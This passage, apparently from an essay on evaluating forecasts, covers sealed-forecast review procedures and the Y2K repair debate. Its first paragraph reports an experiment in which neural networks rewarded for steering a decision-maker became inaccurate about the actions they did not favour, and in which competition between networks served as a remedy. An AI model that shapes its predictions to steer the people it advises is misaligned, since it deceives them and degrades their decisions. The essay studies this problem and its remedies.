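Hudson tested the idea on neural networks that advised a simulated decision-maker with eight possible actions. Networks trained alone became accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker towards and inaccurate about the rest. Networks trained to compete were more accurate overall, and the decision-maker did better. The experiment shows that competition can work as a remedy, but it doesn't show that ordinary training creates the problem, because Hudson deliberately built in a reward for steering.

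The proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information. In practice they don't, so a ministry that always acts on the more hopeful forecast will sometimes act on an honest mistake. Competition doesn't help with the bank, because if every other forecaster gives a 95% chance of failure and depositors panic, the one who says 5% will almost certainly lose.

An agency can combine these methods by asking two forecasters about each policy and trying more than one policy where that is safe. It will still need a review afterwards, because none of the methods shows what effect a warning had.

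### A review procedure

Before it acts, the agency should deposit a sealed, dated copy of the forecast and its assumptions with an outside body, such as a national auditor. This prevents anyone from improving the forecast later, and the agency can still publish it. The copy should give the probability of harm with and without the planned precautions, and say how the forecaster expected people to react. For an AI system, it should also include whatever is needed to rerun the forecast.

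The agency should then record what people did because of the forecast, with dates and costs, including reactions it didn't order, such as canceled trips. It should list separately what people had already planned to do, so that it doesn't credit the warning with work that would have happened anyway.

A forecast should also state in advance what would count as failure, which "serious disruption is possible" does not do. The forecast "at least a quarter of the towns that take no precautions will flood" would fail if fewer of them flooded, and reviewers could check this even if every protected town stayed dry.

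Finally, somebody other than the forecaster should *estimate what would have happened if nobody had acted on the forecast*. Suppose a forecaster gave each of 100 towns a 60% chance of flooding without a barrier, and 80 of them built one. If 16 of those 80 and 11 of the other 20 flooded, the barriers probably worked and the forecast was about right. If only four of the other 20 flooded, the flooding rate was 20% in both groups, and the forecast was probably much too high. The comparison is fair only if the two groups faced similar risks, and some towns may have skipped the barrier because they are on higher ground. Choosing at random which towns get barriers first avoids this problem.

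When no comparison group exists, reviewers can look at what happened before the precautions could take effect, or rerun the model with the actions people actually took, as the Bank of England did with energy prices after the inflation surge. A rerun is weaker evidence because it relies on the model under review. It is weaker still if, as Lucas warned, people would have behaved differently under another policy. Reviewers should therefore give a range and explain what would change it.

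### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In February 1999 a US Senate committee called this "a worldwide collective crisis" in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Governments in English-speaking countries largely trusted the warnings and organized repair programs. The United States spent about $100 billion, and one estimate put the worldwide cost at $500 billion. When 2000 arrived, there were a few minor failures, such as delayed Medicare payments and double billing on some credit cards, but no serious ones.

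The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), judged that the spending had been necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the danger in 1999, concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money had been wasted. He thought organizations should have repaired a few critical systems and fixed the rest only if they failed. He wrote in *Y2K* that everyone claimed victory when the day passed quietly.

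Nobody had sealed a forecast that the outcome could contradict. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said in June 1998 that he didn't know whether the Year 2000 problem would be a "bump in the road" or cause a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. His statement was honest, but almost any result would have been consistent with it. John Koskinen, who led the US government's preparations, said afterwards that without the previous two years of work, the world as people knew it would have ended. Nobody could test that claim either, because the work had been done.

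One of the more precise forecasts changed greatly before the date. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips embedded in machinery to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests had lowered the estimate to 0.001%. For every million chips, expected failures fell from at least 20,000 to ten. An agency that had stated in advance which failure rate would justify checking every device could have cut back its program at that point, although much of the money had already been spent.

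As another early sign, Quiggin noted that nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur that year, which implies almost two in 2000 for each one in 1999. With none in 1999, he put the best estimate for 2000 at zero. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because if three such failures had been expected in 1999, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and five or six would then have been likely in 2000. Repairs were also preventing some failures in 1999. But five or six failures would not have brought down the world economy, so the lack of reported failures was good evidence against the worst predictions.

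The records of what people did are poor. Organizations spent part of the money replacing old equipment they would have replaced anyway, and some of it came from existing computer budgets. Australia's official account of a program that cost an estimated A$12 billion was 17 pages long and, according to Quiggin, contained no attempt to weigh costs against benefits.

The best evidence about what would have happened otherwise comes from countries that prepared less. Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999, and the US and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some poorly prepared countries. Those countries also had few problems, which the Senate committee admitted was "somewhat surprising".

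Defenders of the repairs reply that the comparison is flawed. CFO's *Y2K aftermath* argues that large companies in Italy and Spain had not ignored the problem, and that countries which started late benefited from work done elsewhere. The Senate committee said that some organizations had set their clocks back or switched to manual operation. It also suspected that many failures went unreported. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found some there. Bennett said that people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

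Quiggin answers that if borrowing other people's solutions at the last minute worked so well, Australia should have done the same. This is a strong argument against what Australia spent, but a weaker one against the whole effort, since somebody had to develop the solutions first.

Reasonable people can still disagree about whether the threat was severe, because nobody recorded how much work Italy had done. Suppose someone thinks there was a 50% chance of a severe threat, and that without one, the United States and Italy each had a 99% chance of a quiet January. If the threat was severe but the American repairs worked, the chance of a quiet January in the United States was still high, say 95%, so observing one lowers the 50% only to 49%. A quiet January in Italy could be much more informative. If Italy had done almost nothing, a severe threat would have left it only a 20% chance of escaping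 trouble, and the 50% falls to 17%. But if Italy had quietly done most of the important work, its chance of escape might have been 70%, and the 50% falls only to 41%.

They may also mean different things by "a real threat". The faults were real. In surveys before the date, more than 70% of US companies said they had already had some. Most companies fixed them without the public noticing, which suggests that the faults were common but seldom dangerous. Much less evidence supports the claim that the faults would trigger one another and cause a general collapse. It was most likely worth repairing critical systems but not checking nearly everything, though the surviving evidence is not enough to work out how much money was wasted.

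Party politics had little to do with the dispute, and the Senate committee worked across party lines. But the incentives favored recommending repairs. Quiggin points out that an official who advised against repairs would have taken the blame for any failure, while one who recommended too many could credit them when little went wrong. Neither side had much reason to pay for a careful review.

Agencies could have gathered better evidence cheaply at the time by keeping unrepaired copies of a random sample of programs, setting the clocks on those copies forward to January 2000, and recording what broke and how long it took to fix. This test would have put no real services at risk, and it would have shown how much trouble the repairs prevented in the sampled programs, though it would not have revealed every way one failure might cause another.
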